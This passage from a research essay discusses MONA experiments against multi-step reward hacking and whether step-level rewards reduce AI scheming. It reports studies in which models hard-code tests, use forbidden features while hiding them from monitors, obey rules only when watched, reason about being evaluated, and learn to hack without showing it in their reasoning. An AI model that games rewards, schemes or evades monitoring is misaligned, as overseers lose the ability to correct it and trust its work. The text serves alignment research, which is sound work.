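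David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, told Filan, the host of a podcast on AI safety research, that the evaluator probably did favour more comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not try an evaluator that scored correctness alone. Lindner considers this preference realistic because a person would also find ten copies of one test odd. The preference, as well as the short horizon, may have contributed to the MONA agent's good tests.

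### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash agent summarised an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The team wanted decisions that ignored the applicant's nationality. They built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while income minus expenses predicted it in 70% of cases. A monitor read the summary and penalised any reference to nationality. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

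$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

The ordinary agent scored higher than that, while the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the team changed only the nationality in an application, the agent's score fell sharply, so nationality was influencing its decisions. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score.

In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so training rewarded mentions of nationality. This did not qualitatively change the ordinary agent's behaviour, so the monitor's score seems to have contributed little, perhaps because the model already tended not to mention nationality. The difference between the two agents came from whether the reward for the decision also trained the summary.

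Whether MONA prevents a hack depends less on how many steps the hack needs than on whether its reward arrives after the step that earns it. The team had a frozen model, one that training no longer changes, make decisions from the ordinary agent's summaries. Early in training, the agent's own decisions scored little better than the frozen model's, so the hack needed hardly any cooperation between the agent's two steps. Later, it depended on that cooperation much more. MONA prevented both versions because the reward came with the decision, after the summary.

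### A camera and a longer horizon

The third experiment used a small simulated grid, usually four squares by four, which allowed longer attempts. The grid contained two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per move. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the attempt when it detected a box going in. An agent could earn almost twice as much by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

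Here the team could vary the horizon. If $M$ is the number of steps whose immediate rewards count, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^I(s_j,a_j) + r^A(s_{i+M-1},a_{i+M-1})\Big].$$

Setting $M=1$ gives MONA. (The paper's formula counts steps slightly differently, and this version follows its experiments.) Rewards beyond the horizon have no direct effect, but they can have an indirect one when $M$ is greater than 1. With $M=2$, the reward at the third step influences what the agent does at the second, which in turn affects the return for the first step.

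With accurate approval, MONA produced the intended behaviour, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With random noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, short-sighted agents failed at the task but hacked less than those with very noisy approval, so a poor overseer can lead to more hacking than no overseer.

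How far ahead an agent can safely look depends on how many steps the exploit takes. When the team changed the camera so that it took two or three boxes to block it, agents could look further ahead before they started to hack. A developer who doesn't know the exploit has to guess a safe horizon cautiously. A longer horizon also doesn't reliably earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem where an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with a reward of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91, because it chooses a route that looks better in the middle but ends worse.

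Another test started from an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA training stopped this behaviour in about as many updates as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. This is evidence that MONA can remove a hack an agent has already learned, as well as steer agents away from discovering it.

The gridworld is weaker evidence about whether people could provide such approval. The team calculated the approval from a policy that was optimal for the *intended* reward, with random noise as the only source of error. They also seem to have added approval at every step, so an agent with a long horizon would have counted forecasts of the same success many times. That could exaggerate the effect of the horizon, although blocking the camera earns more reward even without approval.

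Ordinary training did not produce a multi-step hack in every environment. In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but never settled on one, and they eventually bid much as they did under MONA. The team suspects that the training setup was the cause and left this environment out of the main results.

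### How the overseer forms her approval

Approval must not depend on what the step actually leads to. This rules out scores calculated from continuations, like those in *Math-Shepherd*. It leaves the overseer free to spend as long as she likes on a forecast, to ask the agent for an explanation or to consult other people. Farquhar and colleagues arrange the possibilities roughly from safest to least safe:

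| Basis for approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer forecasts how well she could finish the task herself after this step | She rejects good steps that she couldn't follow up |
| She forecasts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | A useless step can look promising |
| She relies on better forecasters, such as a research team or a prediction market | They may foresee a high reward without telling her that it comes from an exploit |
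| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent can nudge her into completing the exploit |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and she uses the result | Any exploit that works in the simulator gets rewarded |
| She uses the result of the real attempt | The incentives are those of ordinary training |

They expect the second option, a forecast of the step's usefulness, to be the right choice in many cases. The main experiments used rather narrow scores of this kind.

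The team also tested an option near the middle of the table. In the loan task, they gave the agent's summary to a frozen model, which made the decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to take nationality into account. The hack returned even though the horizon was one step and the agent couldn't coordinate with its later self. A short horizon is therefore not enough to prevent the hack if information about the outcome reaches the agent through the approval.

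Forbidding the overseer from seeing any consequences can also be stricter than necessary. In the comments on the blog post, a reader asked how MONA would train an agent that uses a computer. One reply recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click, because this seems safe and would prevent many silly mistakes.

### Approval from a trained model

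In a large training run, a trained model would have to supply most of the approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested learned approval in the camera gridworld. Heath first confirmed the original comparison using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, without repeating the full training. Heath then used two simple classifiers to estimate the probabilities of the intended behaviour and of the hack, and used the difference between these estimates as approval.

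| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with accurate approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because this agent failed at the task in nearly nine in ten attempts, and pushing two boxes into a hole takes more skill than pushing in one. The run lasted only 1,536 environment steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most configurations once. Longer training could have produced a competent agent or brought the hack back.

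The classifiers also learned from examples labelled as intended behaviour or hacking. Labelling them requires knowing what the hack looks like, and MONA was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. A better test would train the approval model on people's forecasts, without labels that identify the hack.

### Whether approval brings the old incentives back

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that short-sighted training may achieve less than it seems to. An overseer who wants a capable agent has to imagine where each step leads and judge the result. She then does in her head what ordinary training does with real rewards, and her approval can favour the same bad plans. Filan put this to Lindner using Ngo's example of an AI that writes a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines a book that will sell well and approves, without realising that the finished book will be propaganda.

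Suppose the coding agent's overseer bases her approval of each step on how likely she thinks the visible tests are to pass, and her forecasts are accurate. She gives hard-coding 0.9 and an honest fix 0.5, even if the tests won't run until several steps later. MONA then teaches hard-coding just as an outcome reward would. Her approval has to reflect what she wants from the software, not only her forecast of the measured reward.

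Lindner accepts that a policy with a bad long-term plan could be the best one under MONA, but he doubts that training would find it, because the early steps of such a plan usually look strange and earn less approval than ordinary work. Filan points out that an overseer won't approve of a step that leads to a high reward if she doesn't foresee the reward, or if she foresees it and sees that it comes from an exploit. The danger is that she correctly expects a good result but misses how the agent will get it. Lindner thinks one person is unlikely to judge a step this way but agrees that a prediction market could.

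Filan's other example seems more likely in practice. An agent might propose to set up a second program, or hire a company, to pursue some goal. The overseer can see that this will probably achieve the goal but can't foresee how. If she approves on those grounds, she rewards the expected result without knowing the method. She could refuse to approve such proposals, but delegation is hard to define, and a ban would rule out a lot of useful work.

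Ngo's argument doesn't make the two methods equivalent, though. Ordinary training can reinforce an exploit that nobody has thought of, simply because it works. Under MONA, an exploit's later reward doesn't reinforce it unless the overseer's forecasts reflect that reward. Her mistakes still matter, and a mistaken way of forecasting can affect thousands of steps at once. But the agent can learn from her mistakes only when they affect her judgement of the current step.

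Farquhar and colleagues take seriously another of Ngo's worries, that an agent might plan ahead even though training never rewarded it. It might reason about its own goals and choose an action now that commits it to a course later. Training with a short horizon also doesn't ensure short-sighted goals. Carlsmith expects training in short episodes to make longer-term goals more likely if the training is meant to produce long-term planning, as it is with far-sighted approval.

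### Steps of the right size

MONA does nothing about hacks within a step, so the developer has to choose steps small enough to judge. If the whole attempt counts as one step, MONA is the same as training on the outcome plus an overall rating of the attempt. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough for people to evaluate accurately, and safely below the size at which a single step could cause unacceptable harm. These limits could be severe for a very capable system, though nobody knows how severe.

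Some agents in the coding experiment did learn a single-step hack, writing a long chain of conditions that returned the expected answer for each test. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this, which supports the claim that such hacks are easier to fix, at least where someone has already noticed them. Flattering a user is also a single-step hack, and MONA does not help prevent it.

Moving a step boundary can change what training rewards. If the coding agent writes its patch in one step and runs the visible tests in the next, the test result no longer affects the patch's reward. An overseer who even slightly prefers honest fixes can then discourage hard-coding. But training also no longer distinguishes an honest fix that works from one that only looks right.

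### What the agent can no longer learn

A strategy that the overseer can't appreciate gets no approval, even if it is excellent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second Go game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a mistake and later admired it. A system trained on their approval would probably not have learned it.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example overstates the drawback. Commentators found the move unusual but seemed to understand it once they saw it. Go programs also play moves that make sense to people only about ten moves later, which would be harder to learn from approval. He suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea and expects MONA could go well beyond human ability in some areas, because people can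 often recognise a good research proposal they would never have thought of.

Some theory supports that hope. Farquhar and colleagues show that if approval equals the future reward an expert would expect to earn after the step, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. The agent picks the best next step assuming the expert will then take over, and repeating this at every step cannot lower its expected reward. If approval equals what the best possible policy would earn, the agent becomes optimal. Both results measure success by the environment's own reward, so if that reward has a flaw, the agent can improve by exploiting it.

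Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agrees that the method removes the incentive it targets, but doubts that the agent would remain very capable in practice. An agent deep in a project knows many things that its overseer doesn't. If it is designing an aircraft and proposes emailing a supplier to ask how it tempers the steel in its bolts, the question may be vital or pointless, and the overseer can't tell which without learning a good deal about the design. She has to prefer this email to thousands of other reasonable ones, because the agent has no other reason to choose the one that advances the project.

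The experiments only partly answer this. In both language-model tasks, MONA improved performance on the measures the team cared about, with an evaluator no larger than the agent. But those tasks had two steps and needed almost no background knowledge. The agent could explain each proposal to the overseer, which would help with the aircraft bolts. But explanations also give the agent more opportunity to persuade the overseer of something false, so they reduce some of Byrnes's problem while increasing single-step hacking.

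### When to use it

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. Those systems could do only limited damage, and developers could usually detect a reward hack and correct the reward. In the comments on the blog post, a reader asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked. One reply was that MONA tends to lower the measured reward, while serious reward hacking was still rare. The core team had moved on to other projects and hoped others would continue the work.

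That reasoning assumes that hacks are rare and easy to correct, and the assumption that they are rare now looks dated. The hack that kept recurring in Xiaomi's work on MiMo-V2.6 takes at least two steps, searching for the published fix and building a patch from it. Under MONA, passing the tests would no longer reinforce the search, and an overseer who thought the search irrelevant to the repair could discourage it. The model would still be rewarded for copying the fix once it had found it. Developers can also block access to the published fix, which is simpler and doesn't reduce capability.

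Even in 2025, Farquhar and colleagues made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to find them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. Suppose an agent has learned to send malicious code and a scanner penalises it. With ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the attack still earns reward later. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no reward unless the overseer thought it useful. They conclude that developers who include a monitor's score in the reward should not train over the full horizon unless they can accept the agent hiding its reasoning from the monitor.

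## Do these methods lower the risk of scheming?

A scheming agent behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later, so an evaluator may find nothing in its work to reject. A developer could therefore stop the coding agent from hard-coding tests without making it any less likely to scheme. The argument that finer rewards lower the risk of scheming rests on four claims:

1. Training on the results of long tasks strengthens reasoning that leads to scheming.
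2. Dense or step-level signals can distinguish that reasoning from the reasoning developers want.
3. Withholding credit from it prevents the disposition to scheme, and not only its expression.
4. The new signals do not create comparable incentives of their own.

If the first claim is false, outcome rewards cause little harm of this kind, so finer rewards have little to prevent. If any of the other claims is false, finer rewards may fail to remove the harm or may replace it with a different one.

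### Long tasks and hidden goals

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes how training on long tasks might produce schemers. Developers have commercial reasons to train systems on tasks such as running a company. Gathering resources and influence helps with these tasks, so training rewards it. Hubinger expects that with enough of this training, a model will become a coherent agent with long-term goals, whereas a small amount mostly draws out a character the model learned in earlier training. Most agents with long-term goals would have a reason to behave well in training, because doing so helps them keep those goals until deployment. Once an agent behaves well for this reason, the outcome reward puts no further pressure on its goals.

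In early 2024, Hubinger gave this route a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, the highest of the three routes he considered. In November 2025 he still found it the most concerning, but he thought developers had barely encountered it because they had done little training on long-term real-world tasks. Carlsmith's 25% was for scheming itself, not for catastrophe. Both figures are personal judgements, not evidence that any trained model schemes.

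The claim that a model with long-term goals would behave well in training also depends on an assumption, which Carlsmith calls the *goal-guarding hypothesis*. It holds that a model can protect its goals from change by performing well. If training keeps altering a model's goals however well it performs, the model gains little by pretending.

Some ingredients of scheming seem to grow during reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a part of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour,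 had first reported the rise in September 2025.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader habit they call *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how an environment is rewarded, graded or overseen. It increased in tests of both capability and alignment. In one test, the model's reasoning about being evaluated increased over training when it was told that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, but not when it was told that a score *below* the threshold would. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because metagaming also rose in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant.

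A model that recognises a test has an ability that a schemer needs, but it may have no hidden goal to protect. A competent schemer that recognised a test would try to behave well in it, but in many alignment tests the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed similarly high despite frequent metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found no case where the model took on a malicious character. They had no parallel run with step-level rewards, so we can't tell from their result whether a different reward would have slowed the rise.

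In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether beliefs about a grader change what a model does. They took an early and a late version of o3 from its capabilities training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. For one copy, the documents claimed that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; for the other, they claimed the reverse. The models then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

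| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Differences between percentages shrink near 0 and 100, so for their main coding measurements Højmark and colleagues compare log-odds:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

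where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates of the behaviour under the two sets of documents. On this scale, the gap in broken promises grows from about 0.7 to 4.2.

The late version might just have absorbed the documents better. A test for this general effect used coding-style questions, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks, in 14 sets of coding tasks. The model increasingly sided with the grader against users and leadership, but its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. This makes it more likely that the model was drawn to the grader specifically.

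That is evidence of *reward-seeking*, meaning that a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. A model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. Only the second would be scheming, and the method doesn't distinguish between them. The early steps of the first claim therefore have some support, but it remains a prediction that models that attend to graders will develop hidden long-term goals.

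### What a schemer earns at each step

According to Carlsmith, a schemer needs to understand that it is in training, have goals that extend beyond the current attempt, and aim for reward as part of a strategy to gain power. The last condition makes scheming hard to penalise, because if a developer scores every step, a competent schemer will aim to score well on each one.

Suppose the coding agent follows a scheming strategy in some attempts and a sincere one in the rest. Both write honest fixes, and the schemer never writes down its motive. In the idealised update used earlier, training multiplies the odds of scheming by

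$$e^{\eta(r_S - r_H)},$$

where $r_S$ and $r_H$ are the average rewards of the scheming and sincere strategies. An evaluator who gives 1 to each of eight sound steps gives 8 to both, so the factor is 1 and the odds stay the same. Replacing the single score with eight scores, or with fifty, leaves the difference at zero. Højmark and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reward-seekers in general. A model that correctly anticipates the grader's preferences gives training nothing to penalise.

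A schemer may be at a slight disadvantage in training because it does extra reasoning about its strategy. Carlsmith counts this among the considerations against scheming, since training might favour a model that gets the same results with less effort. If the coding agent writes one extra step of strategic reasoning in each attempt, and each step lowers its reward by 0.05, the odds of scheming halve about every 14 updates at $\eta = 1$. This penalty doesn't apply if the agent does the reasoning inside the network, without writing an extra step.

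Step scores might help more before a model becomes a competent schemer. A model that has just begun to reason about its graders will sometimes misjudge what they reward, or write down a motive that an evaluator can reject. A perfect evaluator could then weaken this reasoning before the model learns to hide it. If step scores help at all, this is a reason to introduce them early in training.

A shorter optimisation horizon could also affect which goals a model acquires. Training would no longer reinforce an early step, such as obtaining access to a server, for the reward it brings fifty steps later. This would somewhat weaken Hubinger's argument for how training could produce long-term goals.

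A shorter horizon wouldn't penalise an agent that already schemes, though, because such an agent expects to benefit after training, which is beyond the horizon however long that is. Far-sighted approval may bring back some of the pressure towards long-term goals, since it still rewards long-range planning. MONA's experiments don't show which effect is larger, because they measured reward hacks rather than the models' goals.

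### Complying only when watched

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) studied a case where a well-behaved policy and a scheming one earn the same reward. They first fine-tuned Kimi K2.6, an openly available language model, on 11,298 invented documents and 718 example tasks. This material gave the model a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a tendency to treat rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. None of it showed the model behaving differently when unwatched.

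They then trained it with reinforcement learning in three workplaces, each with a company rule that made the model serve some users badly. A file told the model whether anyone was monitoring the session. The reward came at the end and depended on the quality of the work and whether the model obeyed the rule. Since every training session was monitored, a model that always obeyed would earn the same reward as one that obeyed only when watched.

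The table shows how much more often the model obeyed in monitored sessions than in unmonitored ones. The figures after training are averages over four runs.

| Company rule | Gap before reinforcement learning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the paid plan whatever the customer needs | 10 points | 95 points |
| Skip the error fixes for users who don't pay | 1 point | 61 points |
| Withhold answers on sensitive topics or pass them to a weaker model | 18 points | 43 points |

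Before this training, the model already showed the kind of reasoning that the reward later strengthened. In one sales session, it weighed the harm of overcharging a charity against the harm to future customers if a reviewer caught it breaking the rule and took it out of service. This scheming is unusual because the agent's misconduct is giving customers honest advice when nobody is watching, but the mechanism doesn't depend on a kind motive.

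The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning creates schemers from ordinary models. A control model without the implanted traits developed no such gap in two of the workplaces, and its smaller gap in the third seemed to come from following the rules rather than from reasoning about oversight. The control had also received much less fine-tuning. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose the wording of each task to bring out scheming motives. They trained for only 20 updates, and by the end some runs had begun to move back towards obeying all the time. The effect replicated fully in one other model and partly in another, but not in the Nemotron models they tried. It also didn't carry over to separate tests in which an agent might scheme to preserve itself.

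Step scores would have helped in this experiment only if they measured something that differed between the two policies. An evaluator that looked only at actions would have scored them equally, but one that read the reasoning could have told them apart. In 92–100% of the cases where the trained model obeyed under monitoring, its written reasoning discussed oversight.

A developer could also change which sessions receive a reward. Suppose 10% of the training sessions look unmonitored to the model but are still scored, and obeying the rule earns a reward of 1. Always obeying then averages 1.0 and obeying only when watched averages 0.9, so at $\eta = 1$ the odds of the policy that obeys only when watched halve about every seven updates. This works with a single reward at the end of each session. The advantage of always obeying shrinks as the model gets better at recognising which sessions are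 really scored, and it disappears if the model can always tell. For this kind of scheming, the range of situations that training covers may matter more than the number of scores in each session.

### What remains after training withholds credit

Even if an evaluator recognises unwanted reasoning, removing the reward for it may not prevent the disposition behind it. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) tests a related idea, that a model won't learn to cheat if it is trained only on honest results.

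The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems along with some tests, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to write special code for the wrong case. When the researchers told it to make sure it passed the tests even if that meant special-casing, it did so 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks. They then fine-tuned one version of the model on these solutions with the instruction in the training data, and another without it.

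On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked less than before with the instruction kept in but significantly more with it left out, even though every solution it had learned from was honest. The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the solutions. Half of it mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. Without the instruction to explain this attention to the tests, the model probably learned to think about passing them unprompted.

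In every model the researchers tried, the same data led to more hacking than the version with the instruction. Compared with where each model started, it raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. A model that often cheats may have more to learn from the honest endings than from the suspicious reasoning.

This design shows that selecting by results can leave an unwanted habit in the training data and strengthen it, but not how often that happens in reinforcement learning. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on only 146 solutions and created the suspicious reasoning with an instruction they later removed. They say this is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They also didn't train on the solutions without the reasoning, which would have tested the proposed cause more directly.

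The experiment supports scoring the coding agent's steps. An evaluator could reject "I could build a conditional to get around the wrong test" even when the agent then writes an honest fix. But such remarks aren't always obvious. One of the researchers looked at ten random examples, of which two seemed clearly suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. The same researcher predicted that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and by 70% for the other models. These are guesses, but they suggest that some of the effect could remain even if an evaluator removed the most visible signs.

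In the discussion of the experiment, a reader made a point that applies to all step-level training. Rewarding a right answer makes the written reasoning that led to it more likely, but doesn't necessarily strengthen the internal computation that first produced that reasoning, because the update favours whichever change makes the same text easiest to produce. Similarly, when training discourages a sentence about passing the tests, a model can stop writing it because passing them is no longer its goal, or because it has learned not to write the sentence.

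Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw the second outcome when they trained a model on coding tasks and used a monitor to penalise signs of reward hacking in its written reasoning. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the model learned to hack without making it obvious in its reasoning. Wong and colleagues found similar evasion when they used monitors to penalise hacks.

The effect of safety training on o3 is more ambiguous. In a test where the model could falsify records, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of capabilities training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They don't yet know whether the model acquired better reasons or stopped writing down the old ones. In another test, where good answers had unwelcome consequences for the model, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions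 rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

### When learned reward hacking spreads

The evidence is better that stopping reward hacks can prevent some wider misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learn to hack can go on to misbehave in situations unlike those in training. Højmark and colleagues connect this with models treating the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task. In an independent experiment, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that misalignment rose when models began to hack, with no comparable rise in models that never learned to hack.

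The hacks can also become more harmful. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning on hacks that cause minor harm raised the rate of successful hacks that cause serious harm from 28% to 78%. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which makes it easier for hacking to spread from one to another. Still, evading oversight is closer to scheming than writing bad code is, and the models hadn't been trained to do it.

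If a finer reward keeps the coding agent from ever learning to hard-code, it could therefore prevent more than hard-coding. This is probably the best empirical argument that these methods could protect against scheming. The argument depends on stopping the hack before the model learns it, but penalties and screening often only delayed hacks or made them rarer.

Inoculation prompting, which permits the hack during training, complicates the argument because it seems to prevent hacking from spreading into wider misalignment while still rewarding the hack. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained this way scored about as well on alignment as models that had never hacked. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the instruction separates the behaviour rewarded in training from the model's behaviour in deployment, where the instruction is absent. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect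 labels* shows roughly the reverse, since training on even honest solutions increased hacking when a permissive instruction was removed.

These results suggest that what a model learns about itself depends on what an action means in context as well as how much credit it gets. A step-level reward changes only the credit. If the coding agent sometimes gets away with hard-coding that its instructions forbid, each success may still teach it that it is an agent that breaks rules when nobody notices. Højmark and colleagues caution that inoculation prompting helps only partly and can still generalise in undesirable ways.

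Preventing hacks also doesn't prevent every change that matters for scheming. In the o3 run where metagaming rose, the model paid more attention to graders even though successful reward hacking remained very rare and the model showed no misalignment on some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' evaluations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think metagaming may be useful for getting high reward in general. If so, a model can learn it even on tasks where the reward has no flaws.

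### Approval as a new goal

Step-level rewards give a model more reason to attend to the evaluator. If the coding agent is scored after each of 50 steps, it gets 50 pieces of information about the evaluator's preferences, whereas an outcome reward would give it a single piece of information about the tests. A developer who uses step-level rewards so that the agent won't care only about results could end up training it to care only about the evaluator's approval.

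Models can acquire something like a goal of pleasing the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward. When given documents describing what the grader wanted, these versions shifted their behaviour towards it by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In the experiments on exploited step scores, models learned to get high scores from an evaluator by using padding, greetings or unsound arguments, though this doesn't show that they had approval as a goal.

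An agent that pursues approval of its current step seems less dangerous in one respect than an agent that pursues a distant result, because it has less use for power. It has little use for money, allies or extra servers unless they improve its next score, while an agent trained to maximise a company's profit over a year has many more uses for them.

Approval-seeking brings other dangers. An agent that seeks approval prefers work that looks right, even if it's wrong, and the gap between how good the work looks and how good it is grows as the work becomes harder for people to check. When no grader is present, the agent has no approval to seek, so its training is little help in predicting what it will do. Training with a short horizon also can't rule out that the agent cares about approval it would receive far in the future, and such an agent might try to take control of the scoring itself.

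A schemer and an agent that likes approval can be hard to tell apart, because both do what the evaluator likes as long as someone is scoring the work. They differ when the scoring stops, because a schemer still has another goal to pursue. Good scores on thousands of steps would therefore be weak evidence about which kind of agent the developer had trained.

Step approval could also make later safety training less effective. Højmark and colleagues argue that training a reward-seeker against its misbehaviour may only correct its beliefs about what developers reward in that setting. A score for every step would make those corrections more precise. An outcome reward can have the same effect, though, and nobody knows how much having more scores adds to it.

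Rewarding short-term approval instead of long-term outcomes looks like an improvement when the evaluator understands the work. It looks much worse when the model can persuade the evaluator or detect when nobody is scoring.

### A comparison that would test the argument

None of the studies discussed here trained matched models on dense and outcome rewards and then compared how much they schemed. The closest experiments each lack part of this comparison. Farquhar and colleagues changed the horizon while keeping the rewards the same, and measured reward hacking rather than scheming. Højmark and colleagues measured attention to graders but didn't vary the rewards or the horizon. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues compared behaviour with and without oversight but used only a reward at the end.

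An experiment could start from the setup in *Training Natural Schemers*. A developer could train some copies of a model with the existing reward, others with scores for each action, and others with scores for both each action and each step of reasoning. All the copies would work under the same company rule, and the developer would use unmonitored sessions to check whether they had learned to obey it only when watched. Training another group with some scored sessions that look unmonitored would separate the effect of more scores from the effect of scoring a wider range of situations.

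The experiment would need more runs than most of the work so far. With the rule about sensitive questions, the gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour ranged from 26 to 71 points over four runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 22 points. Detecting a difference of 20 points between two kinds of reward, with an 80% chance of success at the usual significance level, would take about

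$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 22^2}{20^2} \approx 19$$

runs for each kind. The experiment would also have to check whether a model that stopped writing about oversight still behaved differently without it. Otherwise, a reward that only hid the reasoning would look like a success.

### The optimistic reading

One reason for optimism is that today's models are mostly well behaved. Hubinger agrees, though he worries about future models. A reply to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that reinforcement learning selects only weakly for the traits he fears, and that overcoming a benign starting point would take a lot of selection. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also argues that long-horizon training is unlikely to override the alignment training models already receive.

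If that is right, finer rewards only have to stop a fairly benign model from drifting, not detect a skilled schemer. They would do this by catching exploits before the model learns them and discouraging suspicious reasoning while the model still writes it down. A short horizon would remove some of the pressure to acquire resources. Even an imperfect evaluator could then help, since small corrections early in training would prevent habits that would be hard to remove later. The best support for this reading is that the models in *Shallow Beliefs* that never learned to hack also never became more misaligned.

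### The pessimistic reading

Pessimists can reply that the favourable evidence comes from models whose faults are easy to see. Hubinger points out that the misaligned behaviour found so far has been visible in written reasoning or in test scenarios, and he expects more capable models to hide it better. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, calls the present situation "easy mode" because no model is really superhuman yet. Step approval depends on an evaluator who can judge each step, so it may stop working at about the time the danger becomes serious.

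On this view, finer rewards could make matters worse in the meantime by teaching the model in detail what its evaluators look for and removing the clumsy attempts that would have served as a warning. In Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' experiment, a weak tendency to obey only when watched grew quickly under a reward that did nothing to favour it. A developer who introduced step scores after such a tendency had formed might see scores improve and no sign of the tendency.

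Steven Byrnes objects that if a model keeps learning from results after its initial training, that learning would gradually dilute whatever good character it had at first. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts this exchange and replies that developers could continue alignment training alongside the other learning, as people keep reinforcing their values while they learn new skills. Step-level rewards could be part of that continued training, but they would then have to resist gaming by a model that has had much longer to learn about its evaluators.
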